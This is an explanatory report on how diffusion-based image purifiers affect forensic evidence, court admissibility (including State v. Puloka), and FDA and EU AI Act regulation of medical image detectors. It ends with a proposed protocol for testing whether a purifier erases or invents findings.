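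Everyday file formats are starting to cause the same difficulty. JPEG AI is a new standard that compresses images with neural networks, and *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) reports that it makes leading forensic detectors less accurate. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) reports that detectors of AI-generated images classify real photographs in this format as fake. An examiner may therefore receive a file that has lost its camera traces even though nobody meant to hide anything.

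### Recognizing that an image was purified

If purification leaves its own traces, an examiner could at least tell that someone had processed the file. Tailanián and colleagues left open whether it does. The best evidence since then comes from research on watermarks, the invisible signals that some AI companies put into generated images. People who want to pass such images off as photographs use tools to remove the watermarks, and one common type of tool works like a diffusion purifier.

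Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, trained a separate detector for each of six removal tools, including one of this type. Each detector caught at least 99% of its tool's outputs at a target false alarm rate of 1%. The researchers also edited some of the clean images, such as by blurring or recompressing them, so the detectors weren't just reacting to processing in general.

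An attacker can fool a detector of this kind too. When Goonatilake and Ateniese added an adversarial perturbation to one tool's outputs, 99.97% of them evaded the existing detector. But a newly trained detector separated those outputs from clean images perfectly, because the perturbation was a trace too. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that, under idealized assumptions, a tool can remove traces without leaving new ones if it keeps the content and draws the remaining detail exactly as it occurs in clean images. A purifier is supposed to do nearly the same thing, so better purifiers may be harder to recognize.

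Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RemTraceNet*, covered 23 kinds of processing, including diffusion and BM3D. Trained on only 100 processed images of each kind, their detectors caught an average of 83% to 88% of processed images at a 1% false-alarm rate. They set the alarm thresholds using the test images, so results in practice could be worse.

Each of these detectors is designed for a specific tool. An examiner who doesn't know which tool was used could run all 23 on every photograph, but if each has a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors are independent, about 21% of untouched photographs would trigger at least one alarm. An alarm also doesn't prove forgery, because an honest sender may have used a noise-reduction app.

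General detectors of AI-generated images work without information about which tool made an image, but they can mislabel genuine photographs. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, copied 1,000 real photographs by partly converting them to noise and regenerating them with a diffusion model. The copies looked almost identical to the originals, but the further the photographs had been converted to noise, the more strongly the detector classified the copies as synthetic. The detector relied mainly on coarse and medium-sized patterns, which survive compression and resizing.

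The effect of lighter processing is less certain. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion include an autoencoder, and a photograph can pass through it without added noise. Cozzolino and colleagues found that one of their detectors still recognized 95.5% of real photographs as real after this processing, down from 97.9%. In *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024) found that a different detector labeled most real photographs synthetic after the same kind of processing, and that the camera model became much harder to identify. They then trained a two-stage detector that can separate untouched, processed and fully synthetic images.

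Purification can mislead an examiner by making a forged photograph seem unedited or a genuine one seem to come from an image generator. Mandelli and colleagues warn that investigators could dismiss real photographs of abuse as synthetic.

### Authenticating before purifying

These results imply an order of work for anyone who may need an image as evidence, whichever version a court later admits:

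1. Store the file exactly as it arrived, with a cryptographic hash (a short code, calculated from the file, that no longer matches if anyone alters it).
2. Run the forensic checks on that file or an exact copy of it.
3. Purify a separate copy for the AI model, and record which program and settings produced it.

An examiner who does these steps in the wrong order can redo them if the original file still exists, but a system that overwrites uploads with purified versions permanently destroys the evidence of forgery.

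An automated system can easily run purification and forgery detection in the wrong order. Suppose an insurer purifies every photograph of a damaged car, then uses one vision-language model to estimate the repair cost and report signs of editing. The model might still detect a shadow that points the wrong way, but it can't detect a break in the JPEG grid that the purifier has removed. A report of "no signs of editing" would therefore be weak evidence that the claimant's original file is unedited. The insurer should send the original to a separate forgery detector and only the purified copy to the model that estimates the cost.

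Gating, which purifies only the images that a detector flags, could make the loss worse. If that detector reacts to the same irregularities as a forgery detector, forged photographs will be more likely than genuine ones to be purified, and they will lose the traces of forgery. The system should at least store the detector's alarm with the original file so that an examiner can investigate.

Adversarial perturbations can also fool a forgery detector that reads original files, and putting a purifier in front of it is a poor solution. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested this with detectors that have a diffusion model reproduce an image and measure how well the copy matches, because generated images are usually easier to reproduce than real ones. Purification ran into "fundamental bottlenecks" because perturbations designed to survive a diffusion process tended to survive the purifier as well.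 Adversarial training had similar limits. Running several detectors that rely on different traces may work better, since an attacker would have to defeat both a count of JPEG zeros and a noise fingerprint with the same change to the image.

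## The AI-enhanced video excluded in State v. Puloka

*State v. Puloka*, a Washington State murder case, is a useful guide to how an American court might treat a purified image as evidence. In March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough refused to let the defense show the jury a phone video that it had enhanced with AI. The enhancement was meant to make the video clearer, not to protect against an attack, but it raised the same problem as a purifier because a model had changed the recorded image and nobody could explain how it produced the new details.

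### Ten seconds of blurry video

Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting at a bar. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, his defense was that he had tried to calm a fight, then fired in self-defense and unintentionally killed his opponent and two bystanders. A witness recorded about ten seconds of the incident on an iPhone.

The defense hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker. He enlarged and sharpened the video with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, and processed it further in Adobe Premiere Pro. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, he acknowledged having no forensic training. He didn't know which videos the program's models were trained on or whether the models used generative AI, and he agreed that their algorithms were opaque.

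The State called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defense. He said the enhanced frames had about 16 times as many pixels as the originals, and that the program had added information, removed some of what was in the recording, and changed the shape and color of objects. The position of a hand could matter in a self-defense case, and a hand may cover only a few pixels in a blurry video.

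Fredericks also testified that the enhancement made it impossible to analyze how the video was stored. Video formats store some frames completely and others as changes from earlier or later frames. An analyst can use this structure to judge whether a detail belongs to the moment shown or comes from a neighboring frame.

### Whose acceptance counts under Frye

Washington courts apply the test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 federal case. A party that offers evidence from a novel scientific technique must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the judge considered AI enhancement of trial video novel, so the defense had to prove general acceptance.

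The result then depended on whose acceptance of Topaz counted. Filmmakers use the program widely, but according to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, its commercial popularity did not persuade the judge, who chose forensic video analysts as the relevant community. He found that they had not peer-reviewed the program, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for defense lawyers, adds that Puloka's lawyers offered no validation tests, no scientific publications supporting forensic use and no appeal court decisions approving such video.

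The judge's choice makes sense, because a filmmaker can accept a hand that looks real but is in the wrong place, and a court can't. Resch reports in *Digital Parallel Construction* that Topaz Labs itself, in a post on its forum that month, strongly advised against any forensic or legal use.

Resch also advises lawyers to argue that AI researchers in general don't belong to the relevant community. That is harder to defend, since they measure how often these models invent detail. But including them would probably not have helped Puloka, because their work also links greater realism to greater uncertainty about the scene.

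### Reliability, relevance and prejudice

Washington's Evidence Rule 702, like its federal counterpart, requires expert testimony to be reliable and to help the jury. The judge held that the enhanced video failed this test too, because the process had not produced a transparent, validated picture of what the camera captured. A technique can therefore fail either because the relevant experts don't accept it or because the party offering it can't show that it works.

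Federal courts and many states use the test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) instead of Frye. Under Daubert, judges consider whether the technique can be tested, whether it has passed peer review, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and its general acceptance. Resch argues that current generative enhancement does poorly on all five. The error rate is the most serious problem, because no public forensic study has established how often these consumer tools invent a face or misrepresent a weapon.

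Under Rule 401, evidence must also be relevant, meaning that it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The judge wrote that the enhancement used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. The judge in this case concluded that the video could muddle the eyewitness evidence and lead to a long "trial within a trial" about the software.

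The jury could watch the original video, and another defense expert could base his testimony on it. The enhanced version would therefore have helped mainly by showing details that are hard to see in the original, which are the details the model is most likely to have added.

The trial went ahead with the original video. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole in June.

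The ruling came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts. The defense also made a weak case for the software, offering no validation tests and an expert who couldn't explain it. The ruling is good evidence that a party needs more than that, but a court might treat a better-supported enhancement differently.

### Older methods also create pixels

Fredericks relied partly on the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members include federal, state and local agencies that examine video. Its guidance on resizing describes three established methods:

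- Nearest neighbor copies the closest recorded pixel.
- Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four closest pixels.
- Bicubic interpolation combines the 16 closest pixels, using a formula that keeps edges sharper.

According to Casebriefs' summary of the guidance, nearest neighbor preserves detail best when an analyst is examining small objects. It is less likely to distort an object that covers only a few pixels or to mislead viewers about how much detail the camera recorded. The enlarged image looks blocky, which accurately reflects how little information it contains.

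A defender of AI enhancement can reply that these methods create pixels too. If a program makes an image four times as wide and four times as high, 15 of every 16 pixels are new whichever method it uses. The new values can also be wrong. Suppose four pixels in a row have grey levels of 100, 100, 100 and 200, and the program needs a value halfway between the second and third. Nearest neighbor and bilinear interpolation both give 100. Bicubic interpolation with common weights gives

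$$\frac{-100 + 9\times100 + 9\times100 - 200}{16} \approx 94$$

which is darker than any of the four recorded pixels. Even the original video contains color values that the camera calculated.

The reply is right about the number of pixels, so the factor of 16 was not the strongest argument against the video. A better argument is that the older methods calculate each new pixel from the same image with a published formula, while a generative model also uses learned patterns of what things like guns and faces look like. The older methods can create a faint dark line beside an edge, but a generative model can turn a dark blur into something convincing.

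SWGDE also warns that with machine-learning methods it can be "challenging to identify what processes were applied to the imagery" and to repeat them. Developers could largely solve this problem. If an analyst records the exact model version, settings and random numbers, another analyst can often produce almost the same output. But repeating the process would also reproduce any false detail, so getting the same output doesn't show that the detail was in the scene.

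### Is an enhanced video a duplicate?

A party that wants to prove what a recording shows normally has to produce the original. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 1003, a duplicate is just as admissible unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the duplicate would be unfair. Rule 1001(e) defines a duplicate as a counterpart that "accurately reproduces the original".

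Resch recommends that defense lawyers argue that an enhanced video isn't a duplicate of the original, because it adds invented detail and discards recorded information. The prosecution would then have to justify the video as expert evidence, which must be reliable, or as a visual aid, which must fairly represent what it is meant to show. He warns against objecting only that the video isn't the original, because the prosecution can produce the original file and the judge may then consider the matter settled.

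This is a strong argument against a video like Puloka's, but the word "accurately" is open to interpretation. It can hardly mean that every pixel must match, since an ordinary JPEG copy also changes pixel values. A more sensible test is whether the copy agrees with the original on the details in dispute. Under that test, an enhanced frame could be accurate enough to prove that a red car was present but not to prove its plate number.

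A purified frame may be harder to challenge than Puloka's video because it usually has the same number of pixels as the original and looks much like it. A lawyer could easily present the frame as an ordinary copy without knowing that a model had rewritten it.

### The case for admitting enhanced video

Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's Litigation Section supported the ruling but thought courts might accept similar technology as it develops. The most convincing support for admitting it would be a validation test in which researchers take sharp videos, degrade them until they resemble the footage in a case, enhance them and count how often the program reproduces a hand, face or plate correctly.

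Such a test would give an error rate for similar videos but wouldn't prove that a particular detail is real. Any expert method with a known error rate has this limit, so it isn't a good reason to exclude AI tools forever. The party offering the video would also have to disclose the original video and the software settings. If the developer has updated the software since the party used it, earlier tests might not apply.

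A draft federal rule would allow a similar route even when nobody can explain how a model reached its result. According to the note accompanying the draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), an unexplained process should usually fail, but an expert may overcome the problem by showing how developers trained the system and that validation studies found few errors.

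### Where US law stands in late 2026

Draft Rule 707 is meant to close a gap in the existing rules. Rule 702 already requires an expert who relies on an AI tool to show that the tool is reliable, but the rule doesn't clearly apply when someone else presents the output, such as a police employee who merely "pressed the button" on a face recognition system. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of an officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Under the draft, the party offering such output would have to meet the same reliability requirements, normally by calling an expert.

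Rule 707 would not have changed the result in Puloka, which was a state case where the defense did call an expert. Its explanatory note is still useful because it lists what a judge should examine:

- whether the training data represent the people or objects in the case
- whether tests have validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
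- whether independent evaluators have tested the system
- whether the other side has received enough information about how it works

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments on an earlier version of the rule, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters considered the term "machine-generated" too broad, so the committee limited the revised draft to artificial intelligence and added a duty to notify the other side. But in May 2026 it decided not to advance the rule for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a group that campaigns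 on civil court rules, describes a symposium planned for October to consider whether the rule is needed.

The committee also has a working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party claiming that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item would first have to present evidence of the fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic. A diffusion purifier might fit the draft's definition of generative AI, but it is unclear whether rewriting a real frame for security would count as fabrication. The committee is holding the draft in reserve, partly because only 15 judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues.

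When Resch wrote for the January 2026 issue of *Criminal Legal News*, no published US decision had approved generative enhancement of trial video, and no appeal court had reversed the Puloka ruling. More recent disputes have mostly concerned other uses of AI. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California court ended a case as a penalty after finding that videos submitted as evidence appeared to be AI-generated. Mealey's' *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports on a convicted man who objects that the court watched an AI-generated video of his victim before sentencing him. Neither case decides whether a court may rely on a real recording that a model has altered.

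### Canada's guidance for judges

In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council released non-binding guidelines that explain how existing law applies and address enhancement. According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), judges should ask whether the original is available, whether the tool only improved clarity or also filled in missing information, and whether it could have changed a face or another important detail. If a party openly used AI, judges should test the tool's reliability much as they would test expert evidence. They can also restrict an enhanced video to use as a demonstration.

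This approach is more flexible than Frye because it doesn't make general acceptance a separate requirement. A judge could, for example, admit a brightened video and give little weight to a reconstructed one.

The guidelines also warn against dismissing real evidence just because AI could have faked it. They cite *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case in which the accused questioned the authenticity of police camera footage. The court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected the claim because he had no evidence that anyone had manipulated the footage. Ontario is preparing separate civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due in November 2026, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

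### A number plate read after purification

Courts may eventually face a case in which a security purifier altered a video frame before another model identified a face or number plate. Suppose a camera records a getaway car whose plate ends in either an 8 or a B. A police system purifies the frame in case someone has put an adversarial pattern on the plate. The purified frame shows a sharp 8, the plate reader reports an 8 with 99% confidence, and the plate ending in 8 belongs to the defendant.

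The 99% is the reader's confidence in the purified frame and may be a poor guide to the original. Suppose the recording supports an 8 with a probability of 60% and a B with 40%, and the purifier draws a sharp 8 or a sharp B in those proportions. The reader may be almost certain every time. Five runs with different random numbers would disagree at least once about 91% of the time, which would reveal the uncertainty. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the purifier's prior might favor an 8 every time.

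Puloka is a close precedent if the prosecution wants to show the jury the purified frame. Under Frye, the prosecution would need forensic analysts to accept purification as a way to show what a camera recorded. Acceptance by security researchers would prove little, because they mainly test whether a classifier gives the right answer under attack. The defense could also argue that the frame isn't a duplicate, since the disputed character doesn't accurately reproduce the original. Rule 403 is a further obstacle, because a sharp 8 could easily mislead jurors who would otherwise see that the plate is unclear.

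The prosecution might instead show only the original frame and have a witness report the plate number. This would largely avoid the dispute over duplicates, but not the reliability problem. An expert would still have to show that the purifier and plate reader are reliable together on similar footage, which tests of the reader on unpurified images don't establish. If an officer without expertise reports the result, there is a gap in the current rules that Rule 707 would close. The same arguments apply to face recognition, where a purifier could also change the features being compared.

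The prosecution's best option may be to run the reader on the original frame too. If the reader gives the same number, the prosecution can rely on that result and avoid most of the dispute about purification. If the results differ, a forensic analyst should examine the original, and may have to conclude that the last character is unreadable.

A court may never rule on the purifier if the police use the plate number only as a lead. They could trace the car, find other evidence and leave the software out of their report. Resch describes the same risk with AI enhancement. If an officer swears in a warrant application that he "observed" a plate number that software had produced, the defense can challenge the warrant under *Franks v. Delaware*. The defense has to show that the officer made the false statement deliberately or recklessly, and that the application would not have justified a warrant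 without that statement.

The defense can do this only if it learns about the processing. Resch recommends asking which tools processed the footage, in what order and with what settings, because asking only about "AI" may miss a step. This would be especially useful with a purifier built into a commercial product, since the police may not know it ran. He also recommends requesting the original files, all intermediate and discarded versions, and, for face recognition, the complete list of candidates with their scores.

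If a purifier processed the image, the defense would also need the purification strength, the model version and the random numbers used. If the system uses gating, its records should show whether the detector flagged this frame and why. Without the original frame, the defense can't check the plate or look for forgery traces that purification may have removed. Resch argues that if the prosecution discarded the original, the defense can ask the court to exclude the processed version.

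## What medical-device rules and the EU AI Act require

Medical-device regulators have to judge the software that alters images, ideally before hospitals use it, whereas a court judges an altered image after someone offers it as evidence.

Suppose a company sells a program that marks possible lung nodules on chest X-rays, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has cleared it for sale. The company adds a diffusion purifier in front of the detection model and wants to release it as a security update. In the company's tests on unattacked images, the share of nodules the program finds falls from 90% to 88.5%. Among nodules smaller than 10 mm, a tenth of the total, it falls from 70% to 55%. These figures are invented, but a loss of this kind is plausible.

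### Is it only a security update?

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A binding federal regulation requires a new 510(k) for any later change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" and for any major change to its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is nonbinding guidance, turns this regulation into a series of questions.

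The first question is whether the company made the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other impact on the software or device. If so, the company can usually just document its reasoning and keep it on file. FDA gives the examples of a patch that removes a vulnerability and an update that encrypts a configuration file and adds a passcode and a time-out for remote users. Neither changes the data that the device analyzes.

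A purifier changes the images, so it doesn't fit this exemption. Gating wouldn't help, because the flagged images would still change. The company has to continue to the later questions, and a "yes" to any of those in the table probably means it needs a new 510(k).

| Question | An example where FDA's answer is yes | The purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change add or alter a risk of serious harm that existing safeguards don't cover? | A brain monitor displays a new calculated measure, and an error in it could cause a misdiagnosis | An erased nodule could delay a cancer diagnosis |
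| Does it create or require a new or modified safeguard against serious harm? | An infusion pump's single blockage alarm becomes two more specific ones | The company may need to compare readings with and without purification |
| Could it significantly affect clinical performance? | A new version of an algorithm changes how well a monitor detects dangerous heart rhythms | The program finds fewer small nodules |

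Two of FDA's examples suggest that the company may need a new 510(k) even if it hasn't changed the detection model. Both involve a manufacturer that wants to speed up a laboratory analyzer. Shortening the time a sample spends reacting requires a new 510(k) because it could change the test result, but moving samples to the machine faster does not. A purifier is like the shorter reaction time because it acts before the final reading and can change the result.

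If a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, the FDA expects a new submission even when routine tests turn up nothing unexpected. A change intended as a significant safety improvement, for instance to reduce a known risk, is likely to need a submission for that reason alone. Promoting the purifier as protection against dangerous misdiagnoses therefore makes it harder for the company to call it a minor update.

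The company also can't avoid review by making the change gradually. It must compare each new version with the last one that went through a submission. If it raises the purification strength from 0.04 to 0.06 and later to 0.1, it must compare the 0.1 version with the cleared program, which had no purifier.

The weak point is that the company itself first decides whether the change is significant. If it looks only at overall sensitivity, it may conclude that a loss of 1.5 points isn't significant and file the change as a security update. An FDA investigator can ask for the records, but hospitals and patients would normally have no way to know about the decision.

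### Getting later changes approved in advance

AI developers often want to update their models more frequently than they can file submissions. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan in which the developer lists its intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

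This wouldn't help with the first release of the purifier, because FDA can authorize a plan only as part of a marketing submission, and the company's existing clearance doesn't include one. It would make sense for the company to submit the purifier together with a plan for later versions.

FDA might not accept such a plan. The agency's list of potentially suitable changes includes transforming the model's inputs, but its example is normalization, which typically rescales pixel values by a fixed formula. A purifier can replace parts of the image with content from its prior, which is a much larger change. The company could ask FDA for feedback before filing.

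The agency also wants plans to contain a few specific changes that the maker can test. Retraining the purifier on images from two additional X-ray machines while keeping the purification strength at or below 0.04 might qualify. A security team would most like to improve the purifier as new attacks appear, but that change is almost certainly too vague to qualify.

Under a plan, the company would have to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, using criteria it set beforehand. It would also have to check that performance it didn't intend to change has not declined. If a version fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it can't release that version.

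One of FDA's hypothetical cases is a good model for a purifier. In it, the maker of a patient monitor wants to reduce false alarms, and its plan requires sensitivity to stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The nodule company could likewise promise higher accuracy under attack while limiting the loss of sensitivity on clean images to a set amount.

Whether a purifier passes depends largely on how the company defines that loss. With a margin of two points on overall sensitivity, the purifier in the example could pass, given a large enough test, even though the program misses 15 more of every 100 small nodules. FDA asks makers which high-risk subgroups and challenging cases they will evaluate, and how they will keep a gain in one area from causing an unacceptable loss in another. A separate margin for small nodules would be a good answer, but the guidance doesn't specify one.

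### What FDA's cybersecurity guidance adds

Since March 2023, US law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to include cybersecurity information in their submissions. Makers need a plan for handling vulnerabilities, a process for issuing patches and a list of software components. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains what the agency expects.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter data sent over it. That would include an X-ray on its way to the detector, so the company has good reason to consider altered images. It is less clear that a purifier is the right response. Authenticity, which includes integrity, is one of the FDA's main security objectives, and a cryptographic signature can serve it without changing the image. If the X-ray machine signs each file, the detector can reject any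 file altered afterward. A signature doesn't help if the attacker changes the image before the machine signs it, and older machines may not be able to sign files. The company should be able to explain which attacks remain after using these simpler protections.

FDA's most directly relevant advice for purifiers is that makers should assess safety and security risks separately, and make sure that a measure against one kind of risk doesn't introduce a risk of the other kind. The risk that a purifier will erase or invent nodules therefore belongs in the safety assessment, even if the security team built the purifier.

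The safety and security assessments are hard to weigh against each other. Safety engineers usually combine the probability of harm with its severity. For security, the FDA says past incidents and models can't give a reliable probability of attack, so manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit a vulnerability. A manufacturer may therefore have to compare a vulnerability rated "easy to exploit" with a defense that erases a finding in one image in a thousand. Because the real rate of attacks is unknown, the most honest approach would be to compare the two risks across a range of assumed rates.

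FDA's guidance also lists changes that are generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity, including algorithm changes that leave the software's architecture, structure and connectivity unchanged. Adding a purifier changes the structure, but lowering its purification strength later might not, even though that setting can determine whether an attack succeeds. A company that relied on the list could leave the lower setting out of its security testing.

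Patching quickly could also be difficult. The law requires makers to issue patches as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. If researchers publish an attack that defeats the purifier, and the maker decides it creates such a risk, the quickest fix may be to add more noise. But that change could erase more nodules and therefore require a new 510(k), unless an authorized plan already covers it.

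### What evidence FDA has accepted for denoising software

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The 67-page draft covers a product's whole life, from design to use (Al-Faruque, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, 2025). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, developers should test performance and safety across representative populations, then monitor the product after release for problems such as drift, a gradual change in performance. The draft also includes adversarial inputs, which it calls "model evasion", among the threats makers should consider.

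FDA has been slow to finalize the draft. Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, still treated it as a draft in May 2026, and an FDA guidance agenda puts the final version on its B-list of lower-priority documents.

A binding regulation already imposes many of the same requirements on this product. FDA's rule for medical image analyzers (21 CFR 892.2070) covers programs that detect lung nodules on X-rays. Makers must show that the program improves readers' performance. They must also test enough cases from important patient groups and image types to estimate performance in each. The company can't simply reuse its original results, because they came from a detector that read unpurified images.

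The FDA has also cleared many programs that denoise scans with deep learning, and it publishes a summary of each clearance. These programs are designed to improve image quality, not to defend against attacks, but their makers had to address a similar concern about lost detail.

GE's Deep Learning Image Reconstruction for CT, cleared in 2019 as K183202, is one example. GE scanned test objects called phantoms and measured properties such as noise, sharpness and how well faint objects could be detected. Radiologists also rated images of real patients, reconstructed with the new method and an older one. Phantoms are useful because their contents are known, but a plastic test object looks nothing like the chests in a purifier's training data. The purifier might therefore be more or less likely to remove the object than a real nodule.

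SubtleMR, a program that denoises and sharpens MRI scans, received clearance the same year (K191688). In the denoising test, the signal-to-noise ratio had to improve by at least 5% on average. The visibility of small structures, scored on a rating scale, could differ by no more than half a point on average. The second criterion is a useful precedent because it directly addresses the risk of erasing small structures.

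Its weakness is that it averages the change in visibility across scans, which can hide the loss of a finding. Suppose a purifier leaves nine scans out of ten unchanged, but in the tenth a small structure goes from clearly visible to invisible, a drop of four points on a five-point scale. The average change is only 0.4 points, so the purifier passes. A criterion for purifiers should limit how often findings disappear as well as the average change in visibility.

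Both clearances concerned images for people to look at, and neither summary provides evidence about attacks. But the nodule company has to show how a model performs on its purified images, and an image that satisfies a radiologist may still change the model's answer.

### Two European laws for the same detector

If the company also sells its program in the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation applies. Software that provides information for diagnosis falls into at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk levels, so an independent organization called a notified body has to check that it complies.

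The regulation requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their purpose, and makers must state the limits of that accuracy. Makers must also manage risks, including information security, and show that a device's benefits outweigh its remaining risks. A notified body can therefore already ask how many nodules the purifier erases. A maker generally has to report a planned substantial change to its notified body, much as it would have to file a new 510(k) in the United States.

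The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The article explicitly covers adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"). Where appropriate, the maker must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use them.

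Article 15 doesn't require anyone to use a purifier. Adversarial training, or a detector that sends suspicious images to a radiologist, could also satisfy it if it works well enough. A purifier is hard to justify on security grounds alone, because the article also requires accuracy, but it gives no rule for weighing one against the other. If a purifier raises accuracy under attack by 60 points and lowers sensitivity to small nodules by 15, the company and its notified body have to decide whether both levels are still "appropriate".

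Makers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, along with any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. For the nodule program, the stated accuracy should be that of the detector with the purifier switched on. Continuing to advertise 90% sensitivity would mislead buyers, because that figure describes the detector without the purifier.

The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the medical-device assessment, so the maker doesn't need a separate approval and can combine the documents and tests for both laws. As in the United States, makers can plan some changes in advance. Changes that were planned and documented in the first assessment might not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment.

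European law also covers hospitals that install their own purifier in front of someone else's detector. Under the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance can take on the manufacturer's obligations. The AI Act has a similar rule for substantial modifications. A hospital's IT department could take on these duties without realizing it, particularly if it thinks of the purifier as a network filter.

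### When the AI Act will apply to medical devices

The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk in themselves, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

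A product already on the market when the AI Act's requirements start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the company adds its purifier in 2029 and that counts as a significant design change, the whole detector has to meet the requirements. To avoid this, the company might rush the purifier out before the deadline or leave the detector unprotected, neither of which would be good for patients.

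The relationship between the two laws could also change. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the AI Act's product list, where Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly. Lawmakers would instead take account of the Act's requirements when writing new rules under the device law. The outcome matters to companies planning for 2028. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime, so the delay doesn't allow companies to sell a purifier that hides tumors.

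### Is there a gap in the rules?

None of these American or European rules sets a limit on how many findings a security step may erase or invent. They also leave several practical matters to the company and whoever reviews its product:

- whether tests must include an adaptive attack
- how small or rare a finding has to be before it needs its own result
- whether the radiologist must be told that the model read an altered copy
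- whether the hospital must keep that copy, so that somebody can later find out why the model missed a nodule

One can reasonably argue that the existing rules are enough. They apply to any change that affects a diagnosis, so regulators don't need a special rule for each new technique. A single limit would also be hard to set. Losing one small nodule in a hundred might be tolerable if a radiologist carefully reads every original X-ray, but not if the program decides which patients can wait. Companies might also treat a limit as an allowance and add noise until they reached it. FDA's example of the heart-rhythm monitor makes it fairly clear that a company can't change diagnostic performance and call the result a security patch.

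The opposing argument is that these rules work only if someone checks whether purification damages the images. A company that measures only overall accuracy may believe its purifier has no other effect and never send FDA anything to review. Two notified bodies could interpret "appropriate level" differently and accept very different losses. Hospitals would also struggle to compare products if one company reported erased nodules by size and another reported only an average image score.

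Regulators seem to have most of the legal power they need, since they can already demand evidence and refuse a product that does more harm than good. The rules fall short mainly in what they require companies to measure and disclose, and a figure for the maximum loss would mean little until all companies measured it the same way. FDA could take a much smaller first step by adding an example to its 2017 guidance in which a security update alters the patient's image and the answer to the first question is no.

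## How to test whether a purifier changes findings

The most direct test of a purifier is to run it on unattacked images with known findings and count the findings that are lost or added. Published tests of security purifiers are hard to find, so the protocol below is based largely on research into tools that denoise or reconstruct medical scans.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Compare the findings in each image and its purified copy, by lesion size and contrast | Published for denoising tools, a proposal for purifiers |
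| Insert artificial lesions into real scans | Published for CT and PET |
| Have computed observers and blinded readers look for the lesions | Published |
| Purify each image many times | A proposal, supported by theory |
| Set the largest acceptable loss in advance | A standard statistical method, but the limits are a proposal |
| Attack the purifier and the diagnostic model together | Published in security research, but counting lesions under attack is a proposal |
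| Weigh gains against losses over a range of attack rates | A proposal |

### Pairing each image with its purified copy

For every known lesion, testers record whether the diagnostic model finds it in the original, in the purified copy, in both or in neither. A lesion found only in the original counts as lost, and one found only in the copy counts as gained. Testers also record new false findings in places without a lesion.

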